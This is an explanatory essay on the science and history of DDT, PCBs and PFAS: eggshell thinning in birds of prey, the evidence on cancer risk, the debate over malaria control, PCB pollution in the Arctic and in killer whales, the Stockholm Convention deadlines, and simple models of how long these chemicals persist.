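In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (1967), the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe recorded three egg breakages in 109 peregrine nesting sites examined from 1904 to 1950, and 47 in 168 sites examined from 1951 to 1966. Among sparrowhawks the count rose from one nest in 24 to eight in 27, and among golden eagles from two in 35 to twelve in 48. The parents seemed to have broken most of the eggs themselves. Shooting or egg collecting could remove birds and eggs but would not make parents break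 the eggs that were left. However, observers after the war might have found more breakages simply because they looked harder.

Eggshells in museum collections provided a check that did not depend on how carefully people had observed birds in the field. Collectors empty eggs through a small hole, so nobody can measure the thickness of the shell without breaking it. Ratcliffe instead weighed each shell and divided the weight by the egg's length times its breadth, as the birdwatching blog Birds Outside My Window explains. The division accounts for smaller eggs having lighter shells. His fuller study, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness* (1970), reported that this index had fallen by 19.1 per cent for peregrines, 17.2 per cent for sparrowhawks and 9.9 per cent for golden eagles. The decline began in 1946–47 in peregrines and sparrowhawks.

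The date rules out several other possible causes. Dieldrin, a more poisonous insecticide that British farmers used on seed, arrived only in the mid-1950s, as did most of the fallout from nuclear tests. DDT came into general use right after the war, which fits the date. But much else changed in Britain in 1946 and 1947, and there was also a famously harsh winter.

Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that the shells of three declining species in the United States had thinned by 19 per cent or more, starting in 1947, a change that a British winter could not have caused. They also compared herring gull eggs from five states and found thinner shells where chlorinated residues were higher. All the gull eggs were laid in 1967, so no general change since the war could explain the difference among them.

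But eggs high in DDE also tend to contain other chlorinated chemicals, including PCBs, so researchers could not tell from field surveys which one was responsible. Feeding experiments allowed them to test DDE separately. In 1970 two researchers at the federal wildlife centre in Patuxent, Maryland, reported that captive American kestrels fed DDE laid eggs with shells about 10 per cent thinner than those of kestrels fed clean food. Later work found that captive kestrels' shells grew thinner as the dose rose, and that a given amount of DDE in the egg was associated with the same thinning in captive and wild birds. Wild kestrels near Ithaca, New York, laid eggs averaging between 33 and 42 ppm of DDE from 1969 to 1972, and their shells were also about 10 per cent thinner than shells from before DDT was used.

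Defenders of DDT cited experiments in which chickens and quail ate it and laid normal or nearly normal eggs. Those results were sound, but birds of prey are much more sensitive to DDT than chickens are. A safety test on a convenient species such as the chicken would have missed the effect on birds of prey.

The last piece of evidence came after people stopped using DDT. In Cape May County, New Jersey, mosquito controllers had applied more than half a million pounds of it to the salt marshes between 1946 and 1966. *Organochlorine pesticide and polychlorinated biphenyl residues in selected fauna* (1977) compared residues in nine species there in 1967 and 1973 and found that the averages had fallen by 84 to 99 per cent, though nearly every sample still contained some DDE. Bird numbers took longer to recover. The United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles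 in 1963 and nearly 9,800 in 2006.

The recovery of bird populations is weaker evidence than the feeding experiments, because governments also restricted dieldrin and protected nests, and American biologists released thousands of captive-bred peregrines. Dieldrin was also a second cause of the British decline. Peregrine shells thinned there in 1947, but the population crashed only in the later 1950s, after dieldrin arrived, and many British ornithologists think dieldrin did more of the damage by killing adult birds. It is very well established that DDE thins shells, but how much of the decline it explains varies between populations.

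The damage to birds was also largely reversible. Once their exposure to DDT fell, the surviving birds laid eggs with thicker shells again, whereas a person who breathed in asbestos in 1965 remains at risk for life.

### *Silent Spring* and the American decision of 1972

Rachel Carson, an American marine biologist and writer, published *Silent Spring* in 1962, before anyone had measured the thinning of birds' eggshells. She mainly objected that farmers and public agencies were spreading long-lived poisons over whole landscapes while knowing very little about where they went. One of her examples was Clear Lake in California, where officials killed gnats with a close relative of DDT, diluted to roughly one part in 50 million of water. Grebes, which eat the lake's fish, later died there with up to 1,600 parts per million of the chemical in their fat.

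Carson did not ask for a ban on all pesticides, writing, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used." She accepted that insect-borne disease had to be fought, and warned that careless spraying would breed resistant insects and make the chemicals doctors relied on ineffective. Her arguments on persistence, food chains and resistance have held up well, but in her chapters on human cancer she claimed more than the evidence of the time supported. Manuel (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer Revisited*, traces the suspected link with breast cancer to her book and notes that most studies since the ban have not found a link between DDT and cancer in people.

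In June 1972, after seven months of hearings, William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT in the United States. The official who had presided over the hearings advised against this, because he thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The evidence of harm to wildlife was strong, though critics have treated the disagreement as proof that politics overrode science. Ruckelshaus had to weigh that harm against DDT's value to American farmers, who had other insecticides and were already using less DDT. American use had fallen from 78 million pounds in 1958–59 to 53 million in 1964–65. The order exempted public health uses and let manufacturers continue exporting DDT.

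### What DDT does to people

The WHO's cancer agency, IARC (2015), classifies DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found sufficient evidence in laboratory animals but only limited evidence in people, mainly associations with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, testicular cancer and liver cancer. It found no overall association between breast cancer and the DDT levels in women's blood or fat. The classification reflects the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer, not how many cancers a given exposure would cause.

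Researchers have studied breast cancer far more than any other possible effect. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* counts more than 500 epidemiological studies, most of which tested women's blood when the cancer was diagnosed. *Exposure to environmental chemicals and cancer risk*, a review of Japanese research, concludes from this literature that ordinary exposure in adulthood is not associated with the disease.

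*The Pine River Statement*, a review of DDT's effects on health, points out a gap in that evidence. Most of the studies used blood drawn long after heavy DDT use had ended, and most of the women in them were already adults when DDT arrived. Breast tissue seems to be most vulnerable before birth and around puberty, and among atomic bomb survivors, the extra risk of breast cancer was greatest in women who had been under 20 at the time of the bombings. A study that doesn't measure early exposure could therefore miss a real effect.

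Between 1959 and 1967, when American DDT use was near its height, a study of pregnancy in the Oakland area of California collected and froze blood from thousands of women. Cohn, Wolff and colleagues (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women*, paired 129 women from the study who developed breast cancer before 50 with women born in the same years who had not. Among those who were under 14 in 1945, when DDT went on general sale, the third with the most DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of the third with the least. The study found no link between DDT and risk in women who were older in 1945.

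A fivefold effect is very large, but the estimate is imprecise. Cohn, Cirillo and La Merrill report an odds ratio of 5.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 17.1) in *Correlation of body mass index with serum DDTs predicts lower risk*. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest increase to an enormous one.

Tarone (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, raised a more damaging objection. The fivefold risk appeared only among the younger women, and only after a statistical adjustment for a minor ingredient of commercial DDT that the laboratory could not detect in 35 per cent of the samples. Without the adjustment, no form of DDT was significantly associated with a higher risk. He added that breast cancer rates had fallen among American women born in the two decades after 1945, who grew up when DDT was widespread. Cohn, Cirillo and colleagues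 (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, replied that the body clears the minor ingredient fastest, so it marks recent exposure and adjusting for it helps to separate old exposure from new. They had also planned the comparison by age before seeing the results, which partly answers the objection that the risk appeared in only one subgroup. Many other things affect breast cancer, so the fall in rates is a weaker objection than it appears, but a fivefold risk that depends on one adjustment needs confirmation from other data.

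*DDT Exposure in Utero and Breast Cancer* (2015), from the same research programme, followed 9,300 daughters of the original women and compared 118 who had breast cancer by the age of 52 with 354 who did not. Daughters whose mothers were in the top quarter for DDT during pregnancy had 3.7 times the odds of breast cancer of those in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 1.5 to 9.0). This association was with the minor ingredient of DDT, even though the 2007 study had linked that ingredient to a lower risk in the mothers. Exposure in the womb may have a different effect from exposure in adulthood, or the result may be due to chance. Elizabeth Ward of the American Cancer Society, quoted by KQED, urged caution because there were few cases and other researchers might have little opportunity to repeat the study.

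Cohn, Cirillo and Terry (2019) extended the work on the mothers to cancers diagnosed up to age 54. Women first exposed in infancy again had higher odds of cancer before 50, by a factor of 3.7 (confidence interval 1.2 to 11.3). In Columbia Public Health's *DDT Exposure Tied to Breast Cancer Risk for All Women*, Cohn put the delay between first exposure and cancer at around 40 years, similar to the delay for mesothelioma. All these results come from one group of Californian families, so they do not independently confirm each other. They make harm from early exposure plausible, but nobody has yet established it.

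### Typhus, malaria and lives saved

Even the BRS Secretariat, which serves the treaty that now restricts DDT, credits the chemical in *Collective Action against DDT* with "saving countless lives". Most of them were saved through malaria control. Spray teams coated the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding, and one treatment kept killing them for months. *State of the evidence 2017* (2017) notes that DDT is credited with ending malaria in the United States and Europe, although malaria in the American South was already declining when the spraying began. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, malaria cases fell from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963.

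Nobody has a reliable worldwide total of the lives DDT saved. The US National Academy of Sciences wrote in 1970 that it had prevented 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades, and people still repeat the number. That would be roughly 25 million deaths prevented every year, equal to about half of all deaths worldwide at the time, and malaria had never killed on that scale. A total in the millions, perhaps the tens of millions, is more plausible and would still place DDT among the most useful chemicals ever made.

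These benefits make DDT an awkward example for both sides of the clean-record argument. It caused unforeseen harm all over the world, but it very probably saved many more people than it injured.

### Whether banning DDT killed millions

The novelist Michael Crichton said in a 2003 speech that the DDT ban had caused tens of millions of deaths, mostly of children. Claims like his are one reason DDT appears on lists of supposed false alarms. The claim is true only if a ban stopped countries from using DDT against malaria, DDT still worked in those countries, and nothing comparable replaced it.

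There has never been a worldwide ban on spraying DDT against malaria. The 1972 order applied only to the United States, which had no malaria left to control. The Stockholm Convention, the 2004 treaty on persistent chemicals, allows countries to make and use DDT against disease-carrying insects where they lack safe, effective and affordable alternatives. A country can easily keep that option. The Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes* records Botswana's declaration that it had switched to other insecticides in 1998, partly because it could not obtain good DDT and partly because people complained of stains on their walls, and that it would go back to DDT if a particular mosquito returned. Botswana was using DDT again as late as 2018.

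Malaria's resurgence also began before 1972. The WHO's global eradication campaign, which relied mainly on DDT, ran from 1955 to 1969 and left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria killed the most people. Ceylon stopped routine spraying in 1964 because the disease seemed beaten, and by 1969 it had more than half a million cases a year. India never stopped spraying DDT, but its cases, which had fallen from an estimated 75 million a year to about 100,000 in the mid-1960s, climbed past 6 million in 1976. HIL, the state company that makes India's DDT, told Indian Chemical News that DDT had cut the country's cases from 75 million in the 1950s to 1.4 million in the first decade of this century. That comparison omits the rebound and credits DDT alone for a decline to which drugs, bed nets and other insecticides also contributed.

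In *DDT* (2025), van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues named mosquito resistance as a major reason why countries have moved away from the insecticide. Spraying kills the susceptible mosquitoes and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Farmers sped this up by using far more DDT on crops than health workers used on walls. Ethiopia, which used 1,445 tonnes in 2008, switched away from DDT in 2009 after its main malaria mosquito became resistant.

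The claim has some basis, though. In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. A mosquito that resisted pyrethroids but not DDT then came back, and malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to about 64,000 in 2000, with several hundred deaths that year. Cases fell steeply after South Africa returned to DDT and introduced a better drug. In Uganda, a court order halted DDT spraying in 2008 after one season, and the spraying never resumed, though the order was later lifted. Campaigners also accuse rich countries of using aid to discourage DDT. Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that favours DDT, attacked the European Union for proposing a deadline to end its use at a treaty conference, but also reported that African countries and India had defeated the proposal.

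Cost is the most important remaining argument for DDT. Van den Berg and colleagues calculate that spraying houses with the newest insecticides costs 16 to 24 per cent more per person protected than spraying with DDT, so a fixed budget protects fewer people. Pyrethroids are cheaper than DDT, but resistance to them is common. A health ministry has to weigh the saving from DDT against the exposure of people living in the sprayed houses. The WHO found that exposure in some areas exceeded levels of potential concern, particularly for unborn babies, breastfed infants and spray workers.

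Malaria still killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026), so even a small loss of protection matters. But house spraying of any kind covered only 1.6 per cent of the people at risk in 2023, down from 5.3 per cent in 2010, mostly because costs rose while budgets did not. Restrictions on DDT and outside pressure probably led to deaths in particular places, but the evidence does not support a toll in the millions.

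DDT production and use have nearly ended. World production fell from 6,269 tonnes in 2005 to 309 tonnes in 2023, and use against disease fell from 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 tonnes in 2023. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe used any that year. India, the last producer, said it would stop using DDT at home from April 2025 but would continue to export it. Thirteen countries remain on the Stockholm Convention's register of those that may use or make it. The convention's expert group on DDT met in Geneva in September 2026, and member countries will decide in 2027 whether anyone still needs it, according to the convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*. Down To Earth's *DDT levels have declined in humans, environment since 2004* reports that UN monitoring has found a drop of more than 70 per cent in DDT levels in human milk since 2004.

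## PCBs, worldwide spread and slow decay

Farmers and health workers spread DDT on purpose, but manufacturers meant most PCBs to stay sealed inside electrical equipment. Scientists have nevertheless found PCBs in Arctic lake mud, Antarctic killer whales and human milk. PCBs break down so slowly that leaks from old equipment have become worldwide pollution, which has continued long after production stopped.

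### Why industry wanted PCBs

A transformer changes the voltage of an electricity supply with coils of wire, which get hot. The coils sit in a fluid that must carry the heat away without conducting current. Mineral oil does this, but a fault can set it alight, which is a serious risk in the basement of a hospital or office block. PCBs insulated well, hardly burned, and let manufacturers build smaller and lighter equipment.

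Mass production of PCBs began in 1929. They later had many uses, including in hydraulic fluid, paint, building sealants and carbonless copy paper, according to Koppe and Keys in a chapter for the European Environment Agency. *Predicting global killer whale population collapse from PCB pollution* (Desforges, Hall and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the world produced 1 to 1.5 million tonnes from 1930 to 1993, about half of it in the United States. This world total is less than a hundredth of the weight of asbestos produced between 1900 and 2003.

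Each PCB molecule has two joined rings of carbon atoms that carry between one and ten chlorine atoms. This structure withstands heat, acids and most bacteria, so the stability that made PCBs safe in a transformer also makes them last in the environment. If a substance has a half-life of *h* years, the share left after *t* years is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Some PCBs break down within days in sunlit air but last for decades in cold mud, so PCBs have no single half-life. In the human body, the most persistent ones have half-lives of roughly 10 to 15 years. With a half-life of ten years, an eighth of the original amount is left after 30 years and about 3 per cent after 50.

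### An accidental discovery

In the mid-1960s Sören Jensen, a chemist at Stockholm University, was measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife. His gas chromatograph separated the substances in a sample and drew a peak for each. He could not identify some of the peaks next to those for DDT. These were much higher in white-tailed sea eagles than in fish from the same waters, so the unknown substance evidently lasted in animals' bodies and built up along the food chain. Boiling it in concentrated sulphuric acid did not destroy it.

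Jensen then tested eagle feathers that a Stockholm museum had kept since 1880. The earliest bird to contain the substance dated from 1944, before DDT came into general use, which suggested that the substance was not a by-product of DDT. He used a mass spectrometer to identify it as PCBs. New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (December 1966) described how he had detected PCBs in about 200 pike, in an eagle found dead near Stockholm, and in hair from himself, his wife and their five-month-old daughter. He concluded that the baby had got them from her mother's milk. Monsanto, the American producer, publicly disputed that the chemicals in wildlife were PCBs, though its internal documents show that by 1969 it privately accepted that PCBs had spread widely.

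PCBs had been in mass production for 37 years by then. The lack of any report of them in wildlife was no evidence that wildlife was free of them, because nobody was testing for them. Even ten years without disease among asbestos workers is slightly better evidence of safety, provided that a doctor is checking them for it.

The discovery was partly luck, but a widespread search for either DDT or PCBs was likely to find the other eventually, because both dissolve in fat and survive the treatment chemists use to extract DDT from tissue. The same laboratories could have missed a pollutant with different chemistry. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concludes that some costly consequences of past technologies could not have been foreseen. This is only partly true of PCBs. Their makers promoted them for their stability, but few laboratories could have detected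 traces of them in an eagle before the 1960s.

In 1972 Jensen called for a systematic search for unknown pollutants. *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants* (Martin, 2021) finds that there is still no internationally coordinated search. Martin's research group discovered previously unknown breakdown products of PCBs by accident, while looking for fluorinated chemicals in polar bears. Such accidents make it likely that other pollutants remain undiscovered, but they don't show how many there are or whether they are harmful.

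### How PCBs reach the Arctic

PCBs evaporate slowly. On a warm day, some of the PCBs in a field or landfill turn to vapour, and the wind carries them until they reach colder air and settle on soil, water or snow. When the weather warms, some evaporate again and move on. Chemists call this the grasshopper effect.

PCBs can hop in any direction, but they are much less likely to evaporate from a cold place than a warm one. The vapour pressure of a typical PCB, which drives its evaporation, is very roughly twenty times lower at 0°C than at 25°C. PCBs therefore tend to collect near the poles. The mixture also changes on the way, because molecules with few chlorine atoms evaporate more easily and travel further. Wania and Mackay set out this theory in 1993 under the name "global fractionation and cold condensation".

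Researchers agree that PCBs travel thousands of kilometres, but not on how much of this happens by "hopping", or repeated evaporation and settling. In *Evidence for the ‘grasshopper’ effect and fractionation during long-range atmospheric transport*, Gouin, Mackay and colleagues (2004) called the evidence for worldwide transport "indisputable" but the detailed mechanism uncertain. Some PCBs may reach the Arctic without settling on the way, and *The global re-cycling of persistent organic pollutants is strongly retarded by soils* argues that soils retain much of what lands on them. Cold also slows chemical breakdown, which would raise polar concentrations even without repeated hops. *The result of slow degradation* (2014), an ETH Zurich article, describes work on this explanation by Schenker, Scheringer and Hungerbühler. Scheringer said that knowing the cause would do little to help people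 in the polar regions, because "We can no longer take these substances back out of the environment."

By the mid-1990s, monitoring teams had found PCBs in every sample of surface mud from lakes and rivers across Alaska, northern Canada, Greenland, Norway, Finland and Russia. Concentrations in the mud were low, but PCB levels rise steeply along Arctic food chains, where many animals are rich in fat. Wania and Mackay pointed out that the people most exposed in the Arctic had benefited little from these chemicals. These people also cannot easily avoid exposure without giving up hunting and fishing.

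### Yusho and the evidence on human health

In 1968 about 1,800 people in western Japan fell ill after eating rice oil that contained Kanechlor 400, a Japanese brand of PCBs. It had probably leaked from a heating pipe at the factory. The illness became known as Yusho, or oil disease. The victims had acne-like sores all over their bodies, swollen eyelids, severe headaches and persistent coughs, and the symptoms took more than ten years to subside. Of 11 babies born to women who had eaten the oil while pregnant, two were stillborn. Follow-up studies found that the surviving children grew slowly and had low IQs, and that the victims as a group had a raised death rate from liver and respiratory cancers. In 1979 a similar accident in Taiwan poisoned another 2,000 people.

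The Yusho poisoning showed that oil contaminated with PCBs can do severe harm, but it is poor evidence of the harm PCBs do on their own. Heating turns some PCBs into dibenzofurans, which are far more toxic, and the victims swallowed both. Their doses were also much higher than anyone gets from ordinary food.

Studies of children with lower exposure avoid the problem of extreme doses but have other problems. Jacobson and Jacobson followed children whose mothers had eaten fish from Lake Michigan. At age 11, the children most exposed before birth had lower IQ scores and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. A Dutch study of 400 mothers and babies linked exposure before birth to poorer neurological development at 18 months. The link had disappeared by 42 months, but the more exposed children were less attentive when they played. Fish also contains mercury, which damages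 the developing brain, and Martin notes that it can confound the results of such studies.

PCBs probably impair children's development at exposures that were once common, but the size of the effect is uncertain. These studies fall well short of supporting Koppe and Keys's suggestion that PCBs could be responsible for a substantial part of children's behavioural problems and respiratory disease. The evidence on cancer is stronger. In 2013 the WHO's cancer agency put PCBs in its highest category, "carcinogenic to humans", mainly because of studies of melanoma, a skin cancer.

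### The killer whale projection

Some of the clearest signs of harm outside the laboratory came from Baltic seals. By the 1970s nearly 80 per cent of the females were infertile, and damage to the womb was more common in animals with higher levels of pollutants, particularly PCBs. Killer whales are at even greater risk because many eat seals.

Desforges and colleagues collected measurements of PCBs in the blubber of killer whales from 19 populations. They then built a computer model that tracks individual simulated whales over 100 years. Each calf receives PCBs from its mother through the placenta and her milk, and later from its prey. The more PCBs the mother carries, the less likely her calf is to survive. PCBs also weaken whales' immune systems, making the whales more likely to die of disease.

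Without PCBs, the simulated killer whale population grew by 141 per cent over the century. With PCBs at the measured levels, two of the 19 populations stagnated and eight shrank. The populations off Japan, Brazil, Britain and the Strait of Gibraltar headed for complete collapse, along with the Bigg's whales of the north-east Pacific. Diet matters as much as location, and the seal-eating Bigg's whales carry 10 to 20 times as much PCB as fish-eating killer whales on the same coast.

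Field observations are consistent with the worst projections. *PCB pollution continues to impact populations of orcas and other dolphins* reports that only five calves born to the 36 whales near Gibraltar between 1999 and 2011 lived for more than a year. Observers reported no calves in 19 years among the nine whales off Scotland and Ireland. But according to the paper, the declines cannot be directly linked to PCBs, and a group of nine could die out for many reasons.

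L. Witting published a critique of the projection, and Desforges, Hall and colleagues replied in *Response to L. Witting* (2019) that PCBs were still a major risk. One weakness of the model is that its estimates of how a given dose affects survival come from laboratory animals, because nobody can run PCB feeding experiments on captive killer whales. Killer whales may be more or less sensitive than those animals.

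Data from Norway raise doubts about both the contamination levels assumed in the model and the effects it predicts. Desforges and colleagues put Norwegian whales in the least contaminated group after estimating the females' levels from those of males. *Preying on seals pushes killer whales from Norway above pollution effects thresholds* reports measurements from two seal-eating females. One belonged in the second-lowest of the seven groups and the other in the third-highest, where the model predicts a high risk of population collapse. Yet Norwegian killer whales continue to have healthy calves. Two females are too few to settle anything, but some whales are evidently more contaminated than the model assumed.

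Other threats may matter more than PCBs in some places. *Evaluating anthropogenic threats to endangered killer whales to inform effective recovery plans* modelled a salmon-eating population and found that the supply of salmon affected its growth more than PCBs or boat noise did. But the share of calves that died in the model still rose from 7 per cent at the lowest level of PCB contamination to 50 per cent at the highest.

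This evidence makes serious harm to the most contaminated populations likely, but the forecast that particular populations will collapse within a century is much less certain. Desforges and colleagues also assumed that PCBs build up in each group of whales at a fixed yearly rate. If pollution in the whales' prey falls quickly, the forecast is too pessimistic.

### Why the pollution outlasts a ban

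PCB production ended in Britain in 1978 and in the United States in 1979, though some eastern European countries continued on a large scale until the mid-1980s. But existing transformers stayed in use. A simple model with two stocks of PCBs, one in old equipment and one in the environment, shows how this delays recovery.

Suppose that on the day production stops, the equipment holds 100 tonnes and the environment none. Each year 3 per cent of the PCBs remaining in the equipment leak out, and the environment clears 7 per cent of its load through breakdown and deep burial. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. After *t* years,

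PCBs in equipment = 100 × e^(−0.03*t*)

load in the environment = 75 × (e^(−0.03*t*) − e^(−0.07*t*))

At first, about 3 tonnes leak out each year and there is almost nothing to clear, so the load grows. It peaks after ln(0.07/0.03) / (0.07 − 0.03) years, or about 21, when the environment clears PCBs as fast as the equipment leaks them.

| Years after production stops | Tonnes in equipment | Tonnes in the environment |
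|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 74 | 18 |
| 21 | 53 | 23 |
| 40 | 30 | 18 |
| 60 | 17 | 11 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 |

Forty years after production stops, the environment is about as polluted as it was after ten. PCBs clear from the environment at 7 per cent a year, which would halve the load every ten years if nothing were added. But the equipment keeps releasing more, so in the long run the load halves only every 23 years. If the owners destroyed the equipment in year 10, the environment would hold about 2 tonnes of PCBs in year 40 instead of 18.

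The real environment was already contaminated when production stopped, because companies had been dumping PCB waste in rivers and landfill sites for decades. If the model starts with 20 tonnes already in the environment, the load peaks after about 13 years, and if it starts with more than 43 tonnes, the load falls from the first day. That may be why some industrial regions recovered sooner than the basic model predicts. Martin reports that PCBs in the air around the Great Lakes fell by 3 to 10 per cent a year between 1990 and 2003. In Germany, from 1985 to 2003, babies' intake of PCBs and similar chemicals from breast milk fell to between a fifth and a tenth of its earlier level.

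The Environmental Chemistry Group's *PCB analysis, risk assessment and forensic techniques in UK contaminated land assessments* cites an estimate that about 400 of the 40,000 tonnes of PCBs sold in Britain remain in the British environment. The rest has broken down, is still in use or has moved abroad.

The Arctic has recovered more slowly. PCB levels in many of its top predators remain high and may have stopped falling. *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology* quotes a finding that polar bears in East Greenland had as much PCB in their blubber in 2013 as in 1983, after an unexpected rise from 2010. A change in diet could explain a three-year rise in one population, but the same article says that substantial emissions continue and their sources are unclear.

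### The Stockholm Convention and its deadlines

No country can protect itself from PCBs that arrive on the wind, so controlling them requires an international agreement. Countries adopted the Stockholm Convention in 2001, and it came into force in 2004. The convention has 186 parties and controls 37 chemicals or groups of chemicals, according to the BRS Secretariat's *The Compliance Committee of the Stockholm Convention launches its next phase*.

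The convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are carbon-based chemicals that are toxic, last a long time, build up in living things and travel far. A chemical meets the screening test for persistence if its half-life is more than two months in water, or six months in soil or sediment. It meets the test for long-range transport through the air if its half-life in air is more than two days, which is long enough for the wind to carry it far from its source. An expert committee reviews each chemical that a country nominates, and the member countries then decide whether to list it.

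The convention bans new production of PCBs but gives countries time to deal with old equipment. Countries must make "determined efforts" to take equipment containing PCBs out of use by 2025 and to dispose of the liquids and contaminated equipment safely by 2028 (Harte 2025, *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs*). A country that tries hard but misses a deadline can therefore argue that it has complied.

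The first deadline has passed, and most countries probably missed it. In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported a UN estimate that only 30 per cent of countries were on track for the two goals. There is no official count yet. National reports are due only every four years, and in December 2025 the convention's secretariat was still preparing a progress report for member countries' next conference.

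A study co-written by Lisa Melymuk found that 42 per cent of member countries did not know how much PCB they had or where it was, according to The Hill's *Nations lag on global commitments to eliminate hazardous PCB compounds*. The study found Canada and Czechia close to the 2028 goal, according to EHN's *PCB pollution*. The study also ranked the United States, which signed the convention but never ratified it, among the worst countries for PCB waste. *Assessment of Perceptions and Cancer Risks of Workers* cites an estimate that the world has eliminated only about 17 per cent of its PCBs and reports that 110 contaminated transformers were still in use in Myanmar.

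*Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* puts the equipment and oil still to be destroyed at 14 million tonnes. This is about ten times the weight of all the PCBs ever made, because it includes metal casings and large amounts of oil with traces of PCBs. At $1,000 to $5,000 a tonne, disposal would cost $14 billion to $70 billion. The convention's main international fund had less than $1 billion for all persistent organic pollutants in the funding round covered by the review. A newer programme for PCBs began with six African countries. Replacing old transformers with efficient ones saves electricity, which recovers part of the cost.

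The old oil can be resold until someone pays to dispose of it. The same review reports that people in some developing countries recycle it into skin cream and hair pomade. In Belgium in 1999, PCBs that probably came from illegally dumped transformers got into chicken feed. The authorities discovered the contamination only because the doses were high enough to make the birds ill.

Even if all member countries met both deadlines, PCBs would remain in paint, cable coverings and the sealant around windows. The countries have no fixed date for removing these PCBs, and in 2025 they agreed only to "endeavour to identify" them.

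## PFAS and the replacement of one harmful chemical by another

Most companies stopped making PCBs in the 1970s and 1980s, and the harm since then has come mainly from PCBs already made. PFAS manufacturers also stopped making the two best-known PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, but replaced them with closely related chemicals that raised similar concerns. Replacing a harmful substance with one that proves harmful too is called regrettable substitution.

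### The carbon–fluorine bond

All PFAS contain carbon–fluorine bonds, which the European Commission's *PFAS pollution* ranks among the strongest in organic chemistry. Breaking them takes about 485 kilojoules per mole, compared with roughly 330 for the carbon–chlorine bonds in DDT and PCBs. The fluorine atoms also pack closely around the carbon chain and shield it from chemical attack.

Fluorine holds its electrons so tightly that a carbon chain covered in fluorine barely attracts other molecules, which is why it repels both water and grease. PFOA and PFOS each have eight carbon atoms and an acid group at one end that mixes readily with water. These molecules gather where water meets another material. DuPont used PFOA to keep the ingredients of Teflon dispersed in water while they reacted, and foam containing PFOS smothers burning fuel by spreading a thin film over it.

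Bacteria, sunlight and the body's enzymes can break the weaker bonds in many PFAS, but they hardly affect a fully fluorinated chain. Many PFAS therefore break down only into other PFAS that persist. A stain-proof carpet can slowly release PFOA even if its manufacturer never used any. Very hot incinerators can destroy the chain, but only after someone collects the chemical, which is rarely possible once it has reached a river.

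Estimates of the number of PFAS vary widely. In 2021 the OECD defined them as substances with at least one carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. About 7 million structures in PubChem, a public chemical database, fit that definition, though most appear only in papers and patents. In *The EU approach to PFAS* (2026), the European Court of Auditors puts the number of existing PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. The choice of definition determines which products a ban would cover. The OECD definition includes some medicines and pesticides, whereas one that the EPA uses for reporting by manufacturers leaves out the smallest molecules.

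### From a trace in water to a high level in blood

DDT and PCBs collect in fat, but PFOA and PFOS attach to proteins in the blood and liver. The kidneys filter some of them out, but transport proteins there return most of that to the blood. This recycling differs greatly between species. A female rat clears half of a dose of PFOA in a few hours, while a person takes more than two years. The same daily dose would therefore leave far less PFOA in a female rat's blood than in a person's.

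A one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed tank. Suppose a person drinks *D* litres of contaminated water a day and absorbs all the PFOA in it, and the PFOA has a half-life of *h* days. Once losses match intake, as in the DDT example,

level in blood / level in water = 1.44 × *h* × *D* / *V*

Here *V* is the volume of distribution, the total amount in the body divided by the concentration in blood serum. A published value for PFOA is 0.17 litres per kilogram of body weight, or about 12 litres for a 70-kilogram adult. Researchers measured a half-life of 2.3 years, or 840 days, by retesting 200 people in Ohio and West Virginia after their water companies installed filters. For an adult who drinks 1.2 litres of water a day, the ratio is about 120.

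In Little Hocking, Ohio, the water contained about 3.5 micrograms of PFOA per litre. The formula predicts 420 micrograms per litre of blood serum, and researchers found a median of 354. The published value of *V* was fitted to data from exposed communities in that region, so this is not an independent test. In a study of 108 people with private wells nearby, the ratio of serum to water concentration was about 140.

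If the half-life is 2.3 years, the level reaches 26 per cent of its final value after one year, 78 per cent after five and 95 per cent after ten. It falls at the same rate after the person switches to clean water. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the half-life. For simplicity, it uses the same water intake and *V* for every substance.

| Substance | Carbon atoms | Approximate half-life in people | Predicted blood level as a multiple of the water level |
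|---|---|---|---|
| PFHxS | 6 | 5.3 years | 280 |
| PFOS | 8 | 3.4 years | 180 |
| PFOA | 8 | 2.3 years | 120 |
| PFHxA | 6 | 32 days | 5 |
| PFBS | 4 | 26 days | 4 |
| PFBA | 4 | 3 days | 0.4 |

The half-lives for the last three substances in the table are rough estimates because they come from small groups of people, mostly workers. But the differences are large enough to explain why manufacturers turned to shorter chains. A shorter chain does not always mean a shorter half-life, however. PFHxS, an ingredient of some firefighting foams, has fewer carbon atoms than PFOS but stays in the body longer.

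### How scientists found PFAS in blood and wildlife

In 1968 Donald Taves, who was studying fluoride in human blood at the University of Rochester, noticed that some of the fluorine did not behave like fluoride from tap water. It travelled with a blood protein, and he could measure it only after burning the sample to ash. He concluded that blood contained a second form of fluorine, bound into an organic molecule.

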